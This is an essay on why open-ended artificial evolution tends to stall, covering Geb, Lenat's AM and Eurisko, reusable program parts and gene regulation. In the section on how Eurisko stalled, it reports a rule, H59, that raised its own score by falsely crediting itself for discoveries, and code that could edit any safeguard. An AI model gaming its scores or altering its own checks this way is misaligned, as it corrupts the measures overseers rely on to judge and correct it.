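# Open-ended self-improvement by evolution in artificial systems, and why past experiments stalled

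## What it would mean for a system to evolve without limit

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptations instead of settling into a fixed state. Life on Earth, the standard example, has gone from microscopic cells to animal societies and so far shows no sign of running out of new forms. Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to recreate the properties of living things in software, chemistry and robots, have run evolving systems on computers since the 1950s, many of them hoping for the same behaviour. Most of their systems gain abilities for a while and then stall. Mutations still occur, but they produce no further adaptations.

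### Copy, vary, test, keep

As a procedure, evolution is short. Copy an individual, change the copy a little, test it, keep it if it does well, and repeat.

Suppose a programmer wants to evolve a simulated two-legged walker and describes each candidate with eight bits, for example 0011 0101. The first four bits, read as a binary number, set the leg length (here 3), and the last four set the stepping rate (here 5). These bits are the genotype, the inherited description. The walker the simulator builds from them is the phenotype, and the rule for translating bits into a walker is the encoding. The programmer scores each walker by how far it walks before falling, and this scoring rule is the fitness function. A mutation flips one bit, so the bit is the unit of variation, the smallest piece that a mutation changes.

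The choice of encoding determines which walkers are one mutation away. Flipping the fourth bit shortens the leg from 3 to 2, while flipping the first lengthens it from 3 to 11, even though both mutations change a single bit.

Eight bits describe only 256 walkers, so this search ends quickly, either at the best walker or at a decent one that no single bit flip improves. Larger searches have the same problem. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, notes that individuals that do not interact and face an unchanging test climb to a local optimum and stay there.

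The programmer had a fixed goal, so a search that stops at a good walker has succeeded. Open-ended evolution has no such finishing point, so it differs from optimisation even where the code looks much the same.

Self-improvement is different again, because the procedure that makes the changes also changes. The programmer could add four bits that set each walker's own mutation rate, and lineages would then evolve how they vary as well as how they walk. Taylor argues that this would not keep the search going forever. A population with an evolvable mutation operator and an evolvable encoding can escape local traps, but it still stops improving once every member has reached the top score on a fixed test. For the search to continue, something has to keep changing the test, such as rivals that are also evolving.

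### Definitions, and what they let in

In July 2015, artificial-life researchers met at the University of York to discuss what "open-ended evolution" means. *Open-Ended Evolution*, their 2016 report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, loosely defines an open-ended system as one that can produce "a continual stream of novel organisms" rather than settling into a quasi-stable state in which nothing fundamentally new occurs. Some definitions add that complexity must keep rising. The participants concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution and did not choose a single definition. They listed observable signs: a continuing supply of new adaptations or new kinds of entity, growing complexity, lineages that get better at evolving, and repeated major transitions, in which separate reproducing entities merge into a larger one that reproduces as a unit.

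They also insisted on separating such signs from the mechanisms that might produce them. If a definition of open-ended evolution included a stock of reusable parts, the claim that such evolution needs one would be true by definition.

Endless novelty is easy to produce, even in a system that nobody would mistake for life. At the workshop, Alastair Channon, who builds and tests evolving systems, gave the example of variable-length bit strings selected for greater length. Every extra bit is a new adaptation, and the process has no end.

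One response is to grade the novelty. Taylor, building on earlier work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and others, separates three kinds, which he illustrates with virtual creatures:

- Exploratory novelty fits the existing description of the system: a creature appears with limbs of a length not seen before.
- Expansive novelty requires a new description built from existing concepts: legged movement appears where creatures had only slithered.
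- Transformational novelty requires a new concept: a creature flies where all movement had been on the ground.

The eight-bit walker can produce only the first kind of novelty. Taylor traces the idea to the biologist Conrad Waddington, who wrote in 1969 that some mutations must rewrite existing programmes, not just insert new parameters into them. Taylor maps the ways organisms can alter the copying, the encoding and the test, and finds that all of them yield only exploratory novelty. He looks for the other two kinds in the organisms' building blocks and the laws of the world they live in. These labels depend on the observer's starting description, so someone who began with "movement" as a single broad concept might put flight in a lower category.

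Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put the observer into the definition outright. A system produces a sequence of artifacts: organisms, designs, game strategies. An observer who has seen the first *t* of them tries to predict artifact *T*, with an expected error of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

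$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system must be both novel and learnable. A television showing static isn't novel, because the viewer soon learns the statistics of the noise and is no longer surprised. If the television instead keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, its output isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

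Hughes and colleagues allow for open-endedness that eventually ends. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. They also count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended within its narrow domain. This is hard to reconcile with the distinction between optimisation and open-endedness, since the rules for winning at Go never change. But the opponent does change, because the program trains against itself.

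*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) says the field still lacks a rigorous definition and proposes one based on whether a learner can keep acquiring useful information about its environment.

### How to tell that a system has stalled

A run can keep producing change without accumulating adaptations. The changes may be neutral mutations, or the system may lose old adaptations as fast as it gains new ones. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard began to develop activity statistics to tell these cases apart. Calculating them requires only a record of which components existed when. The experimenter chooses what counts as a component, such as a gene, an organism or a species.

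A simple example has three genes, A, B and C, and six time steps. A gene's score rises by one for every step in which the gene exists, and drops to zero while it is absent. A lasts throughout, B dies out after step 3, and C arises by mutation at step 4.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
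| Total activity | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Genes present | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The total dips at step 4 because B's accumulated score no longer counts once B is gone. In a system that only cycles, such losses cancel the gains and the total levels off.

But perhaps A survived by luck. To check, the experimenter runs a "shadow" alongside the real population. Whenever an agent is born or dies in the real run, a birth or death also happens in the shadow, but to individuals picked at random. Mutation works as before and selection is gone, so whatever persists in the shadow persists by chance. In the version that Channon (2024), in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, sets out, the experimenter also resets the shadow to match the real population at regular intervals, and then subtracts the shadow's points from the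 real ones, gene by gene:

$$a_i^N(t)=\sum_{\tau\le t}\left[\Delta_i^R(\tau)-\Delta_i^S(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\Delta_i^R(\tau)$ is 1 if gene *i* exists in the real run at step τ and 0 if not, and $\Delta_i^S(\tau)$ is the same for the shadow run. As before, a gene absent from the real run scores zero. If A was present in the shadow at only two of the six steps, it scores 6 − 2 = 4, which is good evidence that selection was preserving it. If C was absent from the shadow at step 4, when it first arose, but present there at steps 5 and 6, it scores 3 − 2 = 1, and its persistence looks like luck. The correction lowers the total from 9 to 5.

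A gene with no effect on survival should score below zero as often as above it, so the most negative score in the whole run indicates how far chance alone can move a score. A gene counts as newly adaptive only once, when its score first rises above zero by more than that amount. "New activity" is the total score of newly adaptive genes divided by the number of genes present.

To pass, a system needs new activity that stays positive, and total and median activity that keep growing without levelling off. The median is included because a single long-lived gene can keep the mean rising. For example, if A is always accompanied by two short-lived genes, each replaced after three steps, the mean grows without limit but the median never exceeds 3.

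In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) tested a program that fills a grid with agents that eat one another and pass on traits such as speed and lifespan. They treated each trait value as a gene. Over 20 runs of two million steps, uncorrected total activity kept growing in 8, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. After the shadow correction, no run passed, and new activity was at or near zero in all 20. They judged the curves by eye, and they suggest that counting individuals or species instead of trait values might give a different result.

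### Geb, the system that passed

Channon's own system, Geb, is the main exception. It is a grid of 20 by 20 squares holding at most 400 agents, each controlled by a small neural network that takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can mate with the agent in front, kill it, turn left or right, or move forward. Its genotype is a string of bits, initially one bit long, which the program decodes into rules for growing the network, such as a rule that replaces one neuron with two and specifies their links. Geb has no separate fitness function. Agents that kill and mate effectively leave descendants, and which behavior is effective depends on the other agents present. Geb's mutation operator, a single bit-flip, never changes, so the system is relevant to open-ended evolution but not to self-improvement.

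Geb passed the original form of the test in 2001. Channon then criticized the test because the shadow, which was never reset in that version, had drifted too far from the real population to be a fair comparison, and median activity rose in both the shadow and the real population. Channon (2003) introduced the gene-by-gene correction and reported that Geb passed again. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) gives a fuller account, covering 20 runs. In three the population effectively died out, and in two it stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes both outcomes to the small population. The other 15 runs showed unbounded activity. As of 2024, by Channon's count, no other self-contained artificial system had passed the revised test.

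The test is not easy to fool. In 2005 Adam Stout and Lee Spector tried to fool it with systems that nobody would call lifelike, including randomly drifting populations and populations under fixed or periodically changing fitness functions, but none passed.

It is much less clear what passing the test shows. The early behaviour in Geb is easy to follow. The first dominant species turns in circles while fighting and mating, and then "rebels" evolve that turn to face the circling agents and hold their direction. Channon concedes that new behaviours after that are impossible in practice to understand or even identify, so no one can observe the continuing adaptation that the statistics indicate.

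The complexity of Geb's agents also grows very slowly, only logarithmically with the size of the world. Channon calculates that in a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, far more than any computer could handle, the most complex individual would have about 53 active genes, compared with roughly 20,000 genes in a nematode worm.

Other doubts apply to any system that passes the test. No finite run can prove that a curve has no ceiling, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. The experimenter must also choose the components beforehand, but *TerraLingua* (2026) objects that open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions nobody can fully anticipate. The test has a more awkward gap for anyone asking why systems stall. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the original test as the best available, but notes that its measures do not show whether new activity comes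 from building on earlier gains, recombining them, or neither. Geb's pass therefore cannot settle whether reusable parts matter.

### Where the obstacle might lie

Four things could explain why most artificial systems stall when life apparently has not. One is the unit of variation, since flipping bits or nudging numbers may never assemble what rearranging working parts would. Another is the test, since a system can exhaust the challenges of a fixed one. A third is the environment. Taylor remarks that most computational evolution takes place in very impoverished virtual worlds, and at York Steen Rasmussen reported simulated protocells that could do little but optimise their metabolic rate until they had richer surroundings. The fourth is the amount of computation. Some participants at York thought the sensible default was that these systems are already unbounded and need only more time and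 space, while others thought important enabling conditions were missing. If computation is the obstacle, a stalled system should start progressing again when it gets more of it. If the unit of variation is the obstacle, changing what a mutation can move should help even when the test, the environment and the amount of computation stay the same.

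## The argument that evolution needs reusable parts, and Lenat's Eurisko

Some programmers had tried to produce programs by changing instructions at random, but the method worked only for very short programs. This gave them an early reason to suspect that instructions were the wrong unit to vary. Doug Lenat (1978) applied this experience to biology in *The PLAUSIBLE Mutation of DNA*, a memo he wrote at Stanford. He reasoned that if DNA is a kind of program, random mutation should have failed for life too. Since life succeeded, he conjectured that something must have been steering its mutations.

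### Lenat's conjecture about DNA

Lenat wrote that small random changes to a complex program are "usually fatal, almost never beneficial". He would count any change as progress if it made the program faster or smaller, or let it do one more tiny thing, but he still thought random mutation would never lead to intelligent programs. He pointed to his own success with very short programs, and to work by Fogel and colleagues on evolving simple automata, which had gone well at first and then failed.

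The biological half of the case is much weaker. Lenat estimated that random mutation would need up to $10^{10^6}$ years, a one followed by a million zeros, to produce humans. He listed reasons for pessimism, such as low mutation rates and the loss of good mutations by chance, but showed no calculation behind the number.

Lenat's proposed solution was that DNA had come to guide its own mutations. Evolution began with random changes, he suggested, and some of these happened to create stretches of DNA that acted as heuristics, or rules of thumb about which further changes to try. Suppose one such rule favors thicker fur. The offspring that get thicker fur also get a new rule recording that this kind of change works, while their siblings get a rule recording that it failed. Whichever group leaves more descendants spreads its rule. Because the rules are themselves DNA, they can also guide changes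 to one another.

Lenat suggested that these rules sit in introns, stretches of DNA that cells cut out before they make a protein and whose purpose nobody then knew. A week later, in *A THIRD Idea* (1978), he supposed that the rules also operate throughout an organism's life, guiding the embryo's growth and eventually contributing to ageing. He reworked the original memo as a report in 1980. For artificial systems, only the claim about programs matters, and it can be right even if the guess about introns is wrong.

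### Small steps and stable parts

Eric Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, makes an argument related to Lenat's, but about what a program is made of rather than the rules for changing it. He writes that assembling a new program from primitive instructions usually takes too much computation, because "Code discovery is only possible in bite sized portions." He proposes using macro instructions, which are stored procedures that the search can treat as single instructions. A new program may then be only five lines long, however many primitive instructions those lines set off. Bigger programs have to be divided, say into half a dozen tasks, each of which a handful of existing modules can handle. Baum had argued in *What Is Thought?* (2004) that the genome and the mind are both compact programs of this kind.

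Baum also considers it hopeless to simulate evolution directly, because life has run through some 10^44 creatures and no computer will match that. This figure complicates his argument, because if biological evolution needed that many trials even with its excellent modules, a shortage of computation could explain why many experiments stalled, even if their unit of variation was not at fault.

The idea that complex things need intermediate stages is older. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so a call undoes only the unit he is working on.

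Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man fits a part. Tempus finishes an attempt with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about once in 23,000 tries. Hora finishes a unit about nine times in ten, though he has to make 111 of them. *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016) quotes Simon's estimate that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long. If we count every part each man fits, including the ones he loses, the totals are about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora. That ratio is closer to two thousand, which is still easily large enough to support the conclusion.

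But Hora's advantage comes from stability, not reuse. His 111 units could all be different, and he never needs to use one in a second place. Lenat borrows Simon's word "subassembly" for a whole organism that improves on its ancestors and therefore survives. Such an organism is a stepping stone, and a lineage can have many of these without having any part that it can copy somewhere else.

With that distinction in place, the full argument runs as follows:

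1. In a large program, almost every random change to a single instruction does harm or does nothing.
2. A search can discover only a short piece of code at a time, because each extra instruction multiplies the number of candidates.
3. If the system can store a working piece and call it as one instruction, a long program becomes a short program in a larger vocabulary.
4. Genomes contain such pieces, or rules that aim their mutations equally well, whereas most artificial systems have mutated bits, numbers or single instructions.
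5. So life kept finding new adaptations where artificial systems stalled, and an artificial system with a growing library of working parts should get further.

Lenat supplies the first premise and Baum the next two. The fourth is a claim about biology and the history of the field. Even if all four are true, they show only that reusable parts help. The conclusion also requires that nothing else, such as a fixed test or a poor environment, stalled past experiments.

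### How much a library saves

Suppose a task needs a program of 30 instructions, in a language with 16 primitive instructions, and only one sequence works. A blind search has 16^30 candidates to try. If the program consists of six parts of five instructions each, and the search can test each part separately, finding all six takes at most 6 × 16^5 tests. Adding the parts to the 16 primitives gives a vocabulary of 22 items, and the search then looks for the right sequence of six.

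| Search | Candidates | Time at a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 instructions at once | 16^30 ≈ 1.3 × 10^36 | 4 × 10^19 years |
| Six parts, each with its own test | 6 × 16^5 ≈ 6.3 million | 0.006 seconds |
| A sequence of six from 22 items | 22^6 ≈ 113 million | 0.11 seconds |
| The same, with 1,000 useless items added | 1,022^6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 | 36 years |

Reusable parts cut the search time from longer than the universe will last to about a tenth of a second, but nearly all of that speedup comes from an assumption about testing.

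If the only available test is whether the whole program works, the searcher can't tell a correct part from an incorrect one. It has to try every combination of candidates for the six positions, which is (16^5)^6, or 16^30 combinations again. If a test can judge parts only in pairs, finding them takes 3 × 16^10 trials, or about 3.3 trillion. So a library makes search fast only if something can recognise a good part before the rest of the program exists.

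Baum proposes a design tool in which people choose the subproblems. A programmer names a concept and gives examples of it, an evolutionary search looks for code that computes the concept, and the tool adds the result to the instruction set. If the search fails, the programmer supplies simpler concepts before trying again. This may be a good way to write software, but it is incomplete as a model of open-ended evolution, because an evolving lineage has no programmer to tell it which subproblems are worth solving.

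Useless entries in the library also slow the search, as the last row of the table shows. A thousand of them make the final step take about ten billion times as long. If the library reaches 16^5 entries, roughly a million, the final step takes as long as the original blind search. A system that stores everything it finds will therefore slow down as it learns, unless it can also discard entries or try the promising ones first. Baum wants to do this with an artificial economy, in which pieces of code must earn enough to be kept.

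An opposite objection is that evolution keeps partial gains rather than searching blindly. If every correct instruction raised the score of our 30-instruction program, a single lineage could find the whole program by changing one random instruction at a time and keeping each improvement. That would take about 1,900 tests on average, without any library. This case is as unrealistic as the blind search, because an instruction that reads a value from memory is worthless until another instruction has stored one there. Real tasks need somewhere between 1,900 and 10^36 tests, depending on how often a half-built program does better than its parent.

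Ordinary evolution can climb without a library if half-built programs score well, and it is hard to see how a lineage would find the parts if they don't. The best argument for a library is that parts can be reused across tasks. A part may have been useful long ago on an easier problem whose test has since disappeared. If all six parts are left over from earlier work, the new program needs only the 22^6 step, and climbing towards the new goal would not have provided those parts. This saving requires a sequence of related problems, so the argument for parts also depends on the environment.

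### AM, which ran out of good ideas

Lenat had already seen one program stall before he wrote the memo. His doctoral project, AM (for Automated Mathematician), started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics for exploring them. One heuristic was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM modified and combined its concepts, kept the ones its rules scored as interesting, and built on them. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM worked its way from sets to the natural numbers, arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, it started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of its concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

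Lenat's first explanation was that AM's heuristics were about sets and no longer suited the numbers it had reached. He added some new heuristics by hand, but the share of good concepts rose only slightly. His later explanation, in *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), was about how AM represented concepts. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language LISP that checks whether something is an example of it. The program for "set of sets", for instance, checks that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. If AM replaces "set" with "list", the new program recognises lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. LISP is so closely tied to mathematics that a small edit to a short definition often yields a useful mathematical concept.

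As AM built new concepts from old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The same editing operations now changed something in the middle of a large block of code and usually produced rubbish. This is the first premise of the argument, observed in a working program. But AM's definitions already called one another by name, so AM had a kind of library and still ran into this problem.

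### Eurisko: rules that edit rules

Eurisko, which Lenat began in 1976, was supposed to find its own new heuristics. Lenat stored each heuristic like any other concept, as a "unit" with labelled slots, so that heuristics could operate on other heuristics. The slots recorded details such as when the heuristic applied, what it did, who or what had created it, and its "Worth", a score of up to 1,000 for how useful it had been.

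This failed for years. Each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and another for its actions, and these slots often held more than a page of LISP. Random edits to this code almost always made the heuristics worse. Lenat then divided the code among more and more specialised slots. For example, if many rules finished by printing something, he created a slot just for final printing and moved the common code out of the individual rules. The average code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations started to produce good heuristics again.

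For example, one of Eurisko's rules was to try generalising anything that had worked many times. Eurisko applied this to a successful heuristic, H12, and replaced an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant much more often, but it wasn't actually relevant more often, so Eurisko deleted the new version. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and the one that survived intact was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko had turned a failed mutation into a rule about future mutations, much as Lenat had imagined happening with DNA.

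The change from 60 lines to 3 is about as close as Eurisko comes to a direct test of the unit of variation, since the editing operations stayed roughly the same while the pieces they worked on got smaller. Lenat also tried his biological idea on simulated animals. When mutation was random, the animals barely improved. When heuristics linked related changes, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears, and progress was quick. Both results favour the argument, but Lenat doesn't give figures that show how large either effect was. He also kept revising the slots himself over those six years, so the heuristics were not the only thing that changed.

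### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was at Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a space fleet. Each ship has about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet may have up to 100 ships. The game's designers had run a mathematical model and concluded that about 20 huge ships would be best. Most human players built similar fleets, and Lenat gave Eurisko one to start from.

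Lenat entered 146 game concepts by hand and let Eurisko fight simulated battles, around 10,000 of them by Johnson's account. At first its mutations were random. After each battle it compared the two fleets, looked for rules that would have favoured the winner, and used those rules to guide the next round of mutations. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical tournament battle it lost 50 ships while destroying all 20 of the enemy's. It won the 1981 national tournament, although Lenat had never played the game before.

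Eurisko found one of its best ideas by accident, when a terrible fleet happened to include a tiny, very agile boat that the enemy could not hit. Eurisko made a rule to include such a boat, and then found an unusual ship whose only use was to destroy boats like it. The boat's own value was clear only because the rest of its fleet had been wiped out, and most parts are not tested alone in this way.

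The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of Eurisko's designs illegal or useless. Its more general heuristics still applied, such as choosing a solution that is nearly, but not quite, extreme. Eurisko used them to quickly design a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships, and it won again. According to Johnson, the organisers published the final rules only about a week before the event, and Lenat said that a week would have been too short for the program to settle on a winning design in the first year. This is the strongest evidence from Eurisko for reuse across tasks, although nobody ran the program without the stored heuristics to see how long it would take.

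### How Eurisko stalled

Eurisko collected a parasitic rule along with the useful ones. H59, one of the first heuristics it created, soon had a Worth of almost 1,000, which excited Lenat until he worked out why. Whenever Eurisko produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got part of the credit without contributing anything. Because the rules could edit any code in the system, including any safeguard Lenat might add, he eventually put a small core of code out of their reach.

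A library needs scores to keep it from filling with useless entries, but H59 shows that a rule with access to the scores can raise its own more by corrupting them than by being useful. The repair limited how far Eurisko could improve itself, because it could still change its heuristics but no longer change part of the program around them. Lenat had also let Eurisko edit its own control procedure, and he reports that its attempts always led to bugs.

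Eurisko eventually stalled in most of the areas it explored. In Traveller, its list of things to try shrank over several days of running. A fixed game has a limited amount to discover, so Eurisko may simply have found it all. Its lack of progress in mathematics is harder to explain this way. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, yet it found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already left little to find in the area, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

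Lenat's work on three-dimensional computer chips, an area with far less history, suggests that the second reason was part of the explanation. Eurisko began by combining low-level ingredients such as electric fields and regions of treated silicon, and it quickly reinvented well-known devices like the transistor. James Gibbons, the project's outside expert, decided that this level was too low. The team switched to conduction paths and, after a period of systematic search, reintroduced the heuristics. Almost immediately, Eurisko found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, which became the building block for later designs. Changing the unit of variation helped, but Gibbons, rather than Eurisko, recognized the need for the change.

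In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and Brown argue that representation was central to why the two programs succeeded and then stalled. Both did well as long as small changes in the notation corresponded to meaningful changes in the subject. As discoveries led to new subjects, the old notation fitted worse and the discoveries gradually stopped. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Doug Lenat* (2023), they describe devising suitable representations as a problem no less serious than getting knowledge into the machine, and say they are trying to make Eurisko extend its own set of slots. Eurisko could do this to some extent, adding about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

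In *Discovery Systems*, Ken Haase (1987) drew a similar lesson about notation and meaning. He also observed that AM had seemed likely to lead to automated super-mathematicians, but they never appeared. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to find out why it succeeded and why it stopped. His complaint applies to some extent to Eurisko as well. Lenat and Brown's diagnosis is plausible, but it comes mostly from the people who built the programs, looking back at their own runs.

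If the diagnosis is correct, it weakens the simple form of the argument, because Eurisko stalled even though it had stored parts, high-level mutations, scores for its library entries and rules for improving its rules. Which parts are good depends on the subject, so a library that works well for one set of problems can be useless for the next. The third premise therefore needs an added condition that the system can replace its vocabulary as well as extend it, and can detect when a replacement is needed.

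### Whose knowledge was it?

The physicist David Deutsch raises a more basic doubt about such systems in the chapter on artificial creativity in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). When an evolutionary program produces a robot that walks, he asks, did evolution create the knowledge of how to walk, or had the programmer already put it there? The programmer designed the language for describing movements, chose the mutations, wrote the test and probably adjusted everything until it worked. To find out, Deutsch proposes removing this help by taking a robot built for another purpose, starting it with random code instead of a purpose-made language, and not interfering after that. If the robot acquires a new ability, he would credit evolution.

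Eurisko is an obvious candidate for Deutsch's objection. Every morning, after about 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The fleet problem took 1,300 hours of computing, so he would have done this about a hundred times. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the Traveller win and Eurisko 40%. He had also worried about a version of the objection with AM, whose heuristics might have seemed sensible only because they already encoded known mathematics.

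The best reply is that nobody had the winning fleet in mind. Lenat didn't know the game well, his starting design looked like everyone else's, and the designers' own model favoured 20 big ships. Some of what Eurisko found was too odd for anyone to have planted. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next power of ten below its current size, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before. This trick was new to Lenat, though he had supplied the language in which Eurisko expressed it.

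Deutsch's objection therefore applies more strongly to the representation than to the fleet. Lenat largely supplied the slots, the editing operations and the decision about what level to work at, and he later blamed their failure for the stalls. On that reading, Eurisko was using up what Lenat's well-chosen notation made possible, and could add to that notation only slowly.

His test, however, starts from random low-level code, the condition under which Lenat and Baum expect evolution to fail. A failed run would therefore fit both Deutsch's view that the knowledge always comes from the programmer and Lenat and Baum's view that evolution needs parts to work with. To separate the two, an experimenter could give a system a starting library, stop all human culling, and then change the problem several times. A second copy would work on the same problems with its original library frozen. If the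 first copy pulled steadily ahead, what the programmer supplied at the start could not explain the difference, since both copies received it. Eurisko came closest to this experiment in the 1982 tournament, but there was no frozen copy for comparison, and Lenat does not report a fleet that the program designed without his help.

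## How genomes reuse old parts

The case for reusable parts rests on the claim that genomes contain working pieces that a mutation can put to a new use as a unit. The evidence for this is good, but the pieces are much messier than subroutines in a computer program.

### Genes and their switches

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, usually as instructions for making a protein. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes, so a nerve cell differs from a liver cell mainly in which genes it uses. Other stretches of DNA control which genes a cell uses. Copying starts at a stretch called the promoter. Other stretches act as switches. When the right protein, called a transcription factor, attaches to a switch, the cell copies the gene either more often or less often. Transcription factors are themselves made from genes, and a single one can attach to the switches of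 hundreds of genes.

The protein-coding part of a gene is like a subroutine, and its switches are like the conditions under which a program runs it. A mutation in the coding part changes the protein wherever the body makes it, while a mutation in a switch changes only where or when cells make it. A very small edit to a switch could therefore put a large working part to use somewhere new.

### A mouse gene that triggers fly eyes

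Over a century ago, geneticists described a mutant fruit fly with reduced or missing eyes. The gene responsible, *eyeless*, turned out to be the fly's version of Pax6, a gene in mice and humans. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring activated *eyeless* in other parts of the fly's body, and eyes grew on the wings, legs and antennae.

The method uses GAL4, a yeast protein. One line of flies makes GAL4 only in chosen tissues, such as the patches of a larva that will become legs and wings. Another line carries an extra copy of the eye gene, controlled by a switch that responds only to GAL4. When the two lines mate, their offspring turn on the extra copy wherever they make GAL4.

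*Mouse models for microphthalmia, anophthalmia and cataracts* notes that the mouse gene can also produce an eye on a fly's antenna, and that this is a compound eye, the many-faceted kind that insects have. Mice don't have compound eyes, so the mouse gene can hardly contain the instructions for building one. Those instructions must be in the fly's other genes, which Pax6 activates. According to *The PAX Genes*, a 2024 review, the Pax6 protein attaches to the control regions of many genes. It turns on those that eye tissue needs, turns off those that belong to other tissues, and maintains its own production through a feedback loop.

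Pax6 genes from different animals are only partly interchangeable. In *Cloning and Functional Analysis of Pax6 from the Hydrothermal Vent Tubeworm*, flies whose own Pax6 had stopped working in the eye grew normal eyes when given a working fly gene or a mouse gene. Flies given the tubeworm gene had no heads and died before adulthood. In *Pax6 in Collembola*, genes from two species of springtail, a small relative of the insects, each gave flies extra eyes on their legs and wings. Some of these flies also had deformed limbs, and others died as pupae.

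These experiments show that a small genetic change can redeploy the machinery for a whole eye, but they don't show that moving an eye this way was ever useful in evolution.

### Whole organs, and bodies that adjust to them

Hox genes also make transcription factors, which determine what each section of an embryo becomes. Baum, drawing on a 2005 book by the biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, says that changing one letter of a fly's DNA can produce a second pair of wings in place of its balancing organs, or legs in place of its antennae. The classic examples involved changes to more than one letter. Edward Lewis bred a four-winged fly by combining several mutations in the switches of one Hox gene. In a well-studied strain with legs on its head, a flipped piece of chromosome puts another Hox gene under the control of a promoter that is active in the head.

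Either way, the fly gets an entire organ from a few changes, none of which contains a description of a wing or a leg. Baum takes this as evidence that evolution searches among meaningful outcomes. He seems right that the jump is large but seems to overstate its value, because the four-winged fly never develops a full set of flight muscles for its extra wings.

Limbs show how a single mutation can produce a useful jump. Suppose a mutation lengthens a leg bone. If the genome specified the muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately, each would need a matching mutation. If each of the four changes had a one-in-a-million chance, an animal would have all of them once in $10^{24}$ births. If the other three tissues adjust to the longer bone without mutations of their own, the useful change occurs once in a million births.

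In real limbs, muscles, nerves and blood vessels largely adjust when the bones change. Muscle cells attach to whatever bone is there and grow with use. Nerves branch out until they reach muscles, and many that fail to connect die. Cells short of oxygen release a signal that blood vessels grow towards. Kirschner and Gerhart's theory of facilitated variation holds that a set of core processes has barely changed for hundreds of millions of years, and that these processes are so adaptable that a random mutation in how the body combines them has a fair chance of producing something that works.

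This also partly solves the problem of testing a part before the whole exists. In a growing limb, each tissue runs its own small search with its own test, such as whether a nerve has reached a muscle. Natural selection then has to act only on the finished limb. Baum finds the same pattern inside single cells, which search for the right layout of their internal skeleton. He argues that this is also why the genome can be so short.

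### How the stock of parts grows

Genomes gain new parts mostly by copying old ones. Sometimes a copying error duplicates a gene. One copy can then keep the original function while mutations alter the other. Humans see three primary colours and most mammals only two, because a gene for a light-sensitive pigment duplicated in one of our ancestors and the pigments made by the two copies came to respond to different wavelengths.

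Exon shuffling moves pieces of genes into other genes. Most animal genes consist of exons, which mostly carry protein-coding sequence, separated by introns. An exon sometimes codes for a domain, a region of the protein that folds and works more or less independently. If chromosomes break and rejoin inside introns, an exon can land in a different gene without damaging the coding sequence on either side. Several blood-clotting proteins contain domains that spread between genes in this way.

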